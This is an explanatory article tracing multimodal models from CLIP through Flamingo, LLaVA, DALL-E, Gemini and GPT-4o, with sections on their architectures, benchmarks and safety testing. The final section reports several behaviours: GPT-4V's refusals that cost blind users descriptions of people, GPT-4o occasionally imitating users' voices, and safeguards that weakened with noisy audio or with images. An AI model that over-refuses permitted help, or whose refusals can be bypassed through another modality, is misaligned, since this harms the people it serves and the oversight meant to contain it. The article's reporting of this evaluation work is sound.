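# The rise of multimodal foundation models from CLIP to GPT-4o, 2021–2024

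## Connecting images to language: CLIP, Flamingo and LLaVA

Developers train a foundation model once, on broad data, and then use it for many different tasks. The best-known early ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, worked with text alone. Text, images, audio and video are modalities, or kinds of data, and a multimodal model takes in or produces more than one.

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are usually pieces of words but can also be pieces of images or sounds. The network represents each input as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. An encoder is the part of a system that turns images, sounds or text into embeddings. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

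Before 2021, most image classifiers were trained on photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories, and they could output only labels from that list. The usual list, from a dataset called ImageNet, had 1,000 entries. Adding another meant collecting labelled photographs and training again. Language models had no such list because they learned from raw web text, and OpenAI tried to free image models from one by training them on captions.

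### CLIP: matching pictures with captions

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, without labelling any images by hand. They drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from common words in English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query so that popular subjects would not dominate.

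OpenAI trained CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, from scratch. Each encoder ends in a matrix that maps its output into a shared space, so a picture and a sentence each become one embedding with the same number of dimensions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, measures how close they are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

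The training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. The result is an N-by-N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. Write c(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, and s for a scaling factor. The loss for image i, the quantity that training pushes down, is then

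loss(i) = −log [ exp(s · c(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s · c(i, j)) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is near zero when the true caption has almost all the probability in its row of the table. CLIP computes the same loss down each column, where one caption has N candidate images, and averages the two results, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The factor s, the inverse of the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns s during training. OpenAI capped it at 100 because higher values made training unstable.

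N was 32,768, so each table held over a billion similarities, and each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. In a batch that size, many of the wrong captions for a photo of a dog will also be about dogs, so the model has to do more than tell dogs from cars.

Before trying matching, OpenAI trained a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to predict each image's caption word by word. A simpler model that predicted the caption's words without regard to their order (a "bag of words") learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times faster. Replacing word prediction with contrastive matching made learning another four times faster, or about twelve times faster than with the transformer. Radford and colleagues attributed the difference to the variety of what people write next to pictures, which makes the exact words hard to predict.

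A trained CLIP can do zero-shot classification, that is, sort images into categories without having had any labelled examples of the task. The user writes a short text for each category, the text encoder turns each one into an embedding, and the closest text wins. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives these similarities:

| Candidate text | Cosine similarity | Scaled by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
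| A photo of a dog | 0.30 | 30 | about 99.3% |
| A photo of a cat | 0.25 | 25 | about 0.7% |
| A photo of a car | 0.20 | 20 | about 0.005% |

To get the probabilities, CLIP raises *e* to each scaled value and divides each result by the sum of all three. Only the differences between the scaled values affect the probabilities, and a text whose value is 5 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable. Without the scaling, the same similarities would give probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%.

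The wording of the candidate texts affects accuracy. ImageNet has two categories called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the label alone. Writing "A photo of a" before each label raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5.

With those aids, CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP used. The best previous zero-shot attempt had reached 11.5%, though with far less data and compute. Specialised classifiers of the time reached 88.4%. The "zero-shot" label also needs qualifying, because Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing the model.

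CLIP was poor at counting objects and close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo. It correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in a classic test, fewer than a simple statistical model working on raw pixels. Its larger limitation is that it was designed only to score how well a supplied text fits an image. It cannot generate language, so it cannot write a caption or answer an open question.

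### Flamingo: a bridge between two frozen models

DeepMind's Flamingo, announced in April 2022, used an existing language model to generate text. It is an early example of a bridged model, a multimodal model made by connecting a separately trained encoder to a trained language model. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook by Vo (2026), still describes vision-language models in terms of the same parts: a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them.

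Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built Flamingo from an image encoder that they had trained with CLIP's contrastive loss and from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They froze the parameters of both models and trained only the new parts connecting them. The full system had 80 billion parameters.

One new part of Flamingo is the resampler, which converts the encoder's output into 64 visual tokens. The encoder's output grows with the size of the image and, for video, with the number of frames (Flamingo samples one per second). The resampler uses a fixed set of learned queries, each of which gathers information from the whole output, so the number of tokens stays constant, as does the amount of computation in the next stage.

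That next stage consists of new cross-attention layers, which DeepMind inserted between the language model's existing layers. In cross-attention, each position in the text draws a weighted mixture of information from the visual tokens, but here it can draw only on the image just before it. Information from earlier images reaches the text indirectly, through the language model's own layers.

Adding untrained layers to a trained language model would normally ruin its output, because the new layers initially produce noise. Flamingo avoids this with a gate that multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α) before adding it to the text's representation. The learned number α starts at 0, which makes tanh(α) 0 as well, so the system at first behaves exactly like the original language model. As α changes during training, the new layers gradually add visual information. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter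 version, removing the gate lowered the overall score by 4.2 points and made training unstable. Unfreezing the language model lowered the score by 8.0 points, because the model lost some of what it had learned from text.

The training data mattered even more. DeepMind extracted text and images from about 43 million web pages and kept them in their original order, so the model trained on long sequences of alternating text and images. DeepMind also added about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million short captioned videos. Removing the web pages lowered the overall score by 17 points, more than removing the captioned images did.

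The alternating pages suited Flamingo's prompts, which show the model a few images with the right answers, then a new image for it to answer in the same way. DeepMind tested this on 16 image and video tasks. With 32 examples per task, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems, those trained further on the specific task, on six of them. Four of those wins are more convincing because DeepMind had not used the benchmarks in its design decisions. Flamingo trailed on nine tasks, often by a lot. On VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs, it scored 67.6 against 80.2 for a system trained on 444,000 examples. The sixteenth task had no fine-tuned result for comparison. Alayrac and colleagues also note that Flamingo was worse than contrastive models at classification, so it did not make CLIP redundant.

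### LLaVA: the open and cheap version

Flamingo needed billions of training examples and one of the largest language models of its day. A year later, in April 2023, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University showed that images could be connected to a language model with far fewer resources. Their model, LLaVA, combined CLIP's image encoder with Vicuna, an openly available chat model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connect the two with a single matrix, without Flamingo's resampler or extra layers. They multiply each of the encoder's outputs by this matrix to give it the same length as a word embedding, then put the results into the language model's input sequence as if they were words.

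Training had two stages. The first trained only the matrix, using 595,000 captioned images. The second trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with good responses, while the encoder stayed frozen.

Few instruction-following examples existed for images, and having people write them would have been slow. The LLaVA team instead generated them with a text-only version of GPT-4. For each photograph, the prompt contained several captions written by people and a list of the objects in the picture, with the coordinates of a box around each. From this text alone, GPT-4 generated conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions about the picture. Training on these examples raised LLaVA's score on the team's own test from 21.5% to 85.1%.

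That widely quoted 85.1% is a relative score, though it is easy to misread as accuracy. The test had 90 questions about 30 photographs. Text-only GPT-4 answered them using human captions and object boxes in place of the images, then graded both its own answers and LLaVA's from 1 to 10. LLaVA's grades came to 85.1% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had also supplied the training examples and the test questions, so the evaluation was not very independent. On a harder set of 60 questions about 24 varied images, with detailed descriptions written by hand, LLaVA's relative score was 67.3%, still well ahead of the 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier bridged model. In one error on this set, LLaVA was given a photo of a fridge that held yogurt and strawberries, and answered that there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt in it.

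LLaVA also updated its language model, although doing so had worsened Flamingo's results. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because LLaVA's second training stage was short and used text in the style of a chat assistant, while Flamingo trained for a long time on web data.

LLaVA-1.5 followed in October 2023. It replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network, used a CLIP encoder that took larger images, and added question-answering data. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) trained it on 1.2 million public examples in about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, and it achieved the best results of the time on 11 benchmarks.

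Open models of this kind are now numerous. *NewtPhys* (2026), a test of physical understanding, covered 54 from 18 families. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) included Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, all from Chinese developers, and a direct descendant of LLaVA. Most "open" models come only as downloadable weights, but *Molmo2* (2026) released its data and code as well. The LLaVA recipe remains in use for languages that large developers neglect. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), an evaluation in Polish, tested two LLaVA-style models built for that language.

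The quality has also risen. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) reports that an open model with 8 billion parameters averaged 77.0 on a group of vision benchmarks, compared with 75.4 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024. However, the open model reasoned at length before answering some questions, while GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o also still scored higher on university-level problems, 72.9 to 67.7.

### What the encoder leaves out

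A language model connected to an image encoder receives only the encoder's output, so it cannot recover anything the encoder discards. If two different pictures produced the same embeddings, the language model could not distinguish them. Flamingo and LLaVA both froze the encoder, so later training could not change what it discarded.

This argument is hard to fault logically, but how much it matters depends on what encoders actually discard. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) looked for examples by searching two large image collections for pairs with nearly the same CLIP embedding (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different embeddings (below 0.6) from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. It used 150 of these pairs to build a test called MMVP, with 300 simple questions such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly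 for both images, so guessing would earn 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right, no better than chance, and the original LLaVA about 6%. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, beat chance but scored more than 50 points below people. Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, although this is based on only nine data points. Larger versions of CLIP did clearly better on only two of the nine patterns.

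This evidence supports the objection less strongly than it appears to, because the search compared one summary embedding per image, and LLaVA does not use that summary. It uses the encoder's outputs for the separate patches of the image, 576 of them in LLaVA-1.5. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested whether those outputs contain the missing details by giving the same matching tasks to CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, both using the same frozen encoder. On MMVP, reworked as a choice between captions, CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%. On a test of left and right, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2%.

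Their most convincing experiment retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary as its visual input. Accuracy on left and right was 8.7%, against 68.9% for a comparable version with all the patches. So the encoder had kept the information about position, but CLIP's way of comparing images with texts had failed to use it. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) makes the same point about charts, arguing that poor matching by CLIP does not prove that its encoder lost the content, because a language model can pick up patterns that a simple similarity score misses.

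Still, 36.0% is a poor score, and the choice of encoder does matter. When DeepMind replaced the small Flamingo's encoder with CLIP's, the overall score fell by 5.8 points. Tong and colleagues raised the original LLaVA's score on MMVP from 5.5% to 16.7% by feeding it DINOv2's outputs alongside CLIP's, but the same change raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 24.7% to 28.0%. If discarded detail were the only problem, adding an encoder that keeps it should have helped more.

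Newer models do far better. In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on the MMVP questions and averaged the share of correct pairs over nine categories. GPT-4o scored 71.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.4%, while xAI's Grok 4 scored only 39.7%. The highest score, 84.2%, went to Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision, a bridged model with cross-attention layers much like Flamingo's. The questions have been public since January 2024, so some models may have trained on them, and the ranking deserves little weight. Still, Llama's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that bridging in itself prevents a model from seeing well.

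The models still make more errors on some visual patterns than on others. Across the eleven models, Basappa and colleagues found the lowest averages for the positions of objects (52.3% of pairs), counting (56.1%) and orientation (56.7%). Larger versions of CLIP had brought little improvement on any of the three. The categories are small, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that in a sister test with 15 pairs per category, a single pair moves a score by 6.67 points. The easiest category, whether a particular feature is present at all, averaged 80.3%, more than 20 points above any of these three.

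## One network for several modalities: DALL-E, Gemini and GPT-4o

A bridged model can take in images, but its language model still outputs only text. OpenAI tried a different approach with DALL-E, announced alongside CLIP in January 2021. The company turned each picture into a sequence of tokens and trained a single transformer to predict them one at a time, as language models predict words.

### DALL-E: images as tokens

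Individual pixels would make poor tokens. A 256 by 256 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values in total, and a sequence that long would take far too much memory. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) add in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* that a model predicting pixels uses much of its capacity on fine local detail, at the expense of the larger shapes that make objects recognisable.

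OpenAI therefore trained DALL-E in two stages. The first stage trained a discrete variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. The compressing network divides the image into a 32-by-32 grid and assigns each cell one of 8,192 possible codes. This turns the image's 196,608 colour values into 1,024 tokens, a sequence 192 times shorter. In the rebuilt images, the texture of fur, the writing on a shop front and thin lines sometimes blur or disappear.

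In the second stage, OpenAI froze the autoencoder and trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each sequence starts with up to 256 text tokens for the caption and continues with the 1,024 image tokens. The transformer learns to make the whole sequence probable, one token at a time:

log p(caption, image) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), with k running from 1 to 1,280

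Training gave the image tokens seven times the weight of the text tokens because pictures were the main goal. The user supplies a caption, the transformer samples 1,024 image tokens, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into pixels. DALL-E could also redraw images crudely, for example by showing a cat in the top half of a picture and a sketch of the same cat below. Earlier systems had needed a special design for that.

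DALL-E's random sampling produces images of varying quality, so OpenAI generated 512 for each caption and used CLIP, a contrastive model, to pick the best match. Human judges compared the selected images with those of DF-GAN, an earlier system, on captions from MS-COCO, a standard dataset. In a best-of-five vote, they chose DALL-E's image as the more realistic 90.0% of the time and as the better match for the caption 93.3% of the time. The result is more impressive because DF-GAN had trained on MS-COCO, while DALL-E had never seen its captions. However, the result depended on CLIP's selection as well as the images the transformer generated.

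Image generation then moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that generating tokens one at a time is slow and hard to extend to high resolutions. Diffusion models also produced better pictures.

### What counts as natively multimodal

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines a native multimodal model as one trained from scratch on all its modalities at the same time, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. DALL-E only partly fits this definition, because its transformer was trained on text and images together from the start, but its image tokens came from an autoencoder that OpenAI had trained beforehand. Developers often use "native" more loosely, to mean only that they trained a model on several modalities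 together.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's architecture, so it is impossible to tell whether the model trained on images from the start or was a text model that later gained a ready-made image encoder. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the model first learned to predict the next word in a document, using a large dataset of text and images, which is consistent with either design. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and began to give early access in March 2023. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* reported at the time that it could detect objects, recognise faces and read text in pictures, tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

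Google's Gemini 1.0, released in December 2023, comes closer. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report, describes joint training on text, images, audio and video. Users can mix these in one prompt, and Gemini handles a video as a series of frames. It can also output images as discrete tokens, as DALL-E did. For sound, though, Gemini takes in features from the Universal Speech Model, a separate Google network that was already trained. Google says these features preserve nuances that a transcript would lose. Because it relies on this network, Gemini 1.0 is native in the loose sense but not the strict one, at least for audio. Google also wrote that Flamingo had inspired Gemini's handling of images, but did not specify whether its image encoder had any earlier training.

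OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. The model accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, and generates text, audio and images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single neural network processes all of these inputs and outputs, and OpenAI trained it "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio". In end-to-end training, an error in the output can lead to corrections in every part of the network. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the network from scratch, because a developer can also assemble a network from existing parts and then train it end to end.

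The benefit of a single network is clearest in spoken conversation, where it shortens the delay before a reply. ChatGPT's earlier Voice Mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* gives the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, a single network, took 320 milliseconds on average, about a seventeenth of the delay with GPT-4 and similar to a person's response time.

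The old pipeline also gave GPT-4 only a transcript of the user's speech, which left out tone of voice, laughter and background noise. GPT-4 could not control how its reply sounded either, because it produced only text. GPT-4o receives the audio itself and can, for instance, guess where a speaker's accent is from.

In the first half of 2024, outside testers had access to a version of GPT-4o that generated images, but OpenAI did not release the feature to the public until March 2025.

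For voice, OpenAI has since gone back to using several models. Its third-generation system, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani, explains that earlier voice systems used a tiny separate model to guess when the user had finished talking. GPT-Live's voice model doesn't need one, but it hands harder work to another model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that OpenAI describes the system as an ensemble. It is hard to combine a fast conversational model and a slow, careful one in a single network.

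### The argument for joint training

The case for native training has three premises:

1. Training the parts separately loses information that links the modalities, such as how a tone of voice changes the meaning of a sentence.
2. Training on all the modalities together keeps that information.
3. Joint training does not make the model worse at text.

The argument also assumes that a developer with a good language model can add images to it cheaply, while native training means starting from scratch.

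Voice Mode clearly lost information, because only text passed between its models. The loss is less clear for images, because a bridged model passes on hundreds of embeddings per picture. The experiments on LLaVA showed that these embeddings contain much more detail than CLIP's own matching uses.

Google offered Gemini's results as evidence that joint training works and does not weaken performance on text. Ultra, the largest version, set records on 30 of the 32 benchmarks Google reported: 10 of the 12 for text and reasoning, and all 20 for images, video and speech. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, it scored 62.4%, more than 5 points above the previous best.

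The most publicised result was on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Ultra scored 90.04%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for the best earlier model. Google got this score by having Ultra write out several chains of reasoning, for example 8 or 32, and give the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, Ultra gave its single most likely answer without written reasoning. The claim to have passed human experts depends on this prompting method, because Google reports that Ultra did best with it and the lead over the human estimate was only 0.24 points.

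Google also acknowledged that small changes in training data can shift such scores. A hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, raised Ultra's score on it to 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Such a change could therefore alter which model ranked first.

Gemini Ultra is evidence that a jointly trained model could lead on text in 2023. But Google published no controlled comparison with a bridged model of the same size, trained with the same data and compute, so it is unclear whether joint training improved or reduced Gemini Ultra's performance on text.

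### Early against late fusion

Shukor and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a controlled comparison of early and late fusion on a smaller scale, training 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). In the early-fusion models, one transformer receives image patches after a single linear layer. In the late-fusion models, an image encoder processes the patches first. They trained both kinds from scratch on captioned images, web documents with pictures, and plain text.

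The two designs improved at almost the same rate. Along the line of best results for each compute budget, the loss L falls as a power of the compute C:

- early fusion: L ∝ C^(−0.0492)
- late fusion: L ∝ C^(−0.0494)

With early fusion, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 10.7% (10^(−0.0492) ≈ 0.893). The late-fusion exponent gives almost the same figure. Early fusion did slightly better among small models, but its lead faded as the models grew. It also reached its best results with fewer parameters and more training data than late fusion, and the smaller model takes less compute to run. After further training on LLaVA's instruction data, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on visual questions with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion.

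This is good evidence that a separate encoder has no built-in advantage. It is much weaker evidence against bridged models such as Flamingo and LLaVA, because every model in the main comparison was native. Developers usually bridge models to reuse pretrained parts, which a late-fusion model trained from scratch does not have.

One side experiment did start from an existing language model, which had about 1 billion parameters and had been trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. A native model matched it on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to 1 trillion to match it on plain text and on documents with pictures. Shukor and colleagues argue that native training could be more efficient once the original language model's training is counted. That is fair for a developer starting from nothing, but many already have a language model. The study did not test a pretrained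 image encoder. Its formulas predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model well, but the researchers leave open whether they hold for far larger models.

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained matching sets of models with and without a pretrained visual encoder, up to 2.4 billion active parameters. Text loss was nearly identical, but on multimodal data the models without an encoder did worse at every scale. At the largest compute budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

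Part of the reason is that training starts slowly. A model without an encoder initially gets nothing useful from image tokens and gives them little attention, so it learns little about them. Then the loss drops suddenly. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 0.217 to 0.645 as the loss dropped. A pretrained encoder avoids this delay by supplying useful features from the first step.

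The gap narrowed as compute grew, and Chen and colleagues predict it will close at around 6 × 10²¹ operations, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. They expect it to close later for captions and for reading text in images, where a trained encoder helps most. They extrapolated beyond the measured range and assumed the encoder stays the same size. Most multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder, though a few recent ones, including Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, work without one.

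### When to introduce images

A developer can keep the encoder and still train the language model on images from the start. Some researchers call this early fusion too. The two most relevant studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this approach improves vision.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained each model on 1 trillion tokens and varied how many were text before any images appeared. Models that started on images later were worse at both understanding and generating them. But the delay also cut visual training from about 500 billion tokens to 100 billion, which could explain much of the decline.

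Han and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after training on different amounts of text. Models first trained on more text attended less to image tokens, and their image-processing layers were less active. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model learns to guess from the text. The pattern is suggestive, but it concerns activity inside the network, not the accuracy of its answers.

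In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) kept the total amounts of text and captions fixed, so starting the captions later packed them into a shorter period. These are their results for a model with 1 billion parameters. Lower losses are better, and MME is a test of questions about images.

| Images introduced | Captions as share of data from then on | Caption loss | Text loss | MME accuracy |
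|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6% |
| After 16,000 steps | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 71.2% |
| After 24,000 steps | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9% |
| After 32,000 steps | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4% |

Adding images later made the model better at predicting captions and worse at text. In the last row, the model was trained on no plain text once the captions began, an extreme setup that few developers would use. Even in the other rows, models that predicted captions better were not clearly better at answering questions about images. The advantage on captions also shrank with size, from a gap of 0.159 between the first and last rows for a model with 300 million parameters to 0.095 for this one. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend including images from the start, although their largest model had only 3.5 billion parameters.

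### What joint training does to text

How much text ability suffers depends partly on the network's design. When Han and colleagues trained a transformer that used all the same weights for text and images, it handled both worse than models trained on one modality alone. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, eliminated this drop in performance in a test with very simple data. With real photographs, text prediction was still slightly worse.

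In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how adding multimodal data affects text performance. They trained native models, which have no image encoder, on 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal ones. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. However, they estimate that matching the text loss of a text-only model takes 4.7% more compute with one multimodal token per ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three. The claim that text performance does not suffer is therefore roughly right for benchmark scores, as long as the developer adds compute for the images instead of cutting the text.

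Wu and colleagues also found that their multimodal models did better than text-only ones at questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. The smallest models barely differed, but the advantage grew with size, up to the largest, which had 3 billion active parameters. This is some of the most direct evidence that joint training teaches a model something that text alone does not.

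## How safety testing changed with images and voice

A photograph or voice recording can reveal who someone is, roughly how old they are or where they come from, even if nobody mentions it. Developers therefore had to test multimodal models for problems that seldom arose with text, such as identifying strangers. They also had to check whether a model that refused a harmful written request would still refuse it as a picture or as speech.

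### CLIP: bias in the choice of labels

CLIP sorts images into whatever categories the user writes, so in 2021 OpenAI had no fixed list of outputs to check for bias. It tested CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces and added categories that could expose harmful associations, including "criminal" and several animals. CLIP put about 14% of the Black faces in an animal category, compared with under 8% for every other racial group. It also often put children and teenagers in the harmful categories, but did so much less once OpenAI added the category "child", which showed that the harm depended partly on the labels the user chose.

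OpenAI also tested CLIP on surveillance tasks. CLIP picked the right name for a celebrity's face from a list of 1,000 names 43.3% of the time, without specific training to recognise faces. Commercial systems did better, so OpenAI saw little appeal in CLIP for ordinary facial recognition. It was more concerned about unusual kinds of surveillance, where no specialised system existed and CLIP could be used without extra training data.

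### GPT-4V: photographs of people

Two years later, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-4V, a model that could discuss a photograph in full sentences. The company described the release in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its published report on the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. According to the card, the first stage began in March 2023 with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people and people with low vision. Nearly 200 of its users tried an app that described their photographs. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. They reported that the app made mistakes confidently, such as describing a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes warned them not to use it to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

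More than 1,000 other early users tried GPT-4V over three months. OpenAI sampled their prompts to learn what people would ask about pictures and used the results to refine its tests.

Several of those tests had no close equivalent for text. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in photographs of celebrities, politicians and OpenAI employees, who stood in for private individuals. OpenAI reports that the model refused more than 98% of these requests. It also tested requests for inferences that an image cannot support, such as what job a woman has or which of two people is more dangerous. Early versions of the model often answered with stereotypes, but the final version refused every such request in OpenAI's internal test.

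OpenAI also measured how well GPT-4V could work out where someone had taken a photo, an ability that could expose a person who did not want to be found. The model could usually get no closer than the city.

For medical images, the main concern was accuracy. OpenAI relied on red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful or unwanted behaviour. Testers with medical training found that GPT-4V could answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another. It could also confuse left and right, because a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function.

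The restrictions on photographs of people conflicted with what blind users wanted. Testers at Be My Eyes repeatedly asked for descriptions of the people they met, of relatives in old photographs and of themselves, which sighted people can get by looking. GPT-4V refused most questions about traits such as age and race, as well as requests for names. As a compromise, OpenAI worked on letting the Be My Eyes app describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether visually impaired people should get special consideration in future. The 98% refusal rate is good evidence that the model followed OpenAI's policy, but the policy made the model less useful to blind people, who had the most to gain from it.

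### GPT-4o: testing speech with written prompts

GPT-4o launched with text and images in May 2024. Its system card came out three months later and concentrated on voice. More than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had tested the model from March to June. OpenAI divided the work into four phases:

1. Ten people tested an early version that handled only text and audio, one exchange at a time.
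2. Thirty people tested a version with image input and some early safeguards.
3. Sixty-five people tested a version that could also generate images.
4. Sixty-five people talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app, and could show it video.

OpenAI already had many written safety tests and wanted to reuse them. Its text-to-speech model, Voice Engine, converted each prompt to audio, GPT-4o replied in speech, and OpenAI graded a transcript of the reply.

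OpenAI acknowledges several limits to this method. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and an apparent failure by GPT-4o might be an error by Voice Engine. Synthetic speech also lacks much of what real calls contain, such as background noise, varied intonation and people talking over each other. Transcripts cannot capture a strange voice or sound effect in the reply.

For the privacy tests, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the one it released. The scores are shares of correct responses:

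| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifies the source of a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The second test checks whether the model refuses too often. If someone recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should name Abraham Lincoln, because the words identify him regardless of the voice. The released version still got 17% of these cases wrong. The third test mixes questions that GPT-4o should refuse, such as how intelligent a speaker is, with questions about accent, which it should answer cautiously. GPT-4o's score of 0.84 is therefore hard to compare with GPT-4V's perfect score on unsupported inferences, which measured only refusals.

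In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, a failure that a text model cannot have. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices that the company had created with actors. It also added a separate classifier that checks the voice while GPT-4o is speaking and ends the conversation if the voice does not match the preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about one alarm in 25 was false. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may end too many conversations in other languages.

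OpenAI also studied whether a synthetic voice could change people's political opinions. More than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a person's. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human ones. A week later, the effects of the AI clips and AI conversations were both close to zero.

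OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and barely medium for text. In the text study, the model was no more persuasive than professional writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI used a different method for the voice study, so the ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive than writing.

### How far text-based safety training carries over

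Much of this work relied on the assumption that safety training on text would carry over to other modalities, and OpenAI had direct evidence of this for speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe output in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the same tests in audio. It answered 81% of harmless requests in text and 82% in audio. Voice Engine generated the spoken prompts from recordings of 27 voices from a wide range of countries, and GPT-4o's safety behaviour did not vary noticeably between voices.

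The converted tests are good evidence for clear speech in a quiet setting. But OpenAI also mentions anecdotal signs that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened with poor recordings, noise, echoes or interruptions. It published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The converted tests could not have measured it because their synthetic speech had none of these problems. In 2023, OpenAI had already cited research showing that images can weaken a model's refusals.

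The tests for the most dangerous capabilities depended even more on text. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, then covered cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company tested GPT-4o on text in all four areas but on voice only for persuasion. In a summary of the card, it nevertheless concluded that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks".

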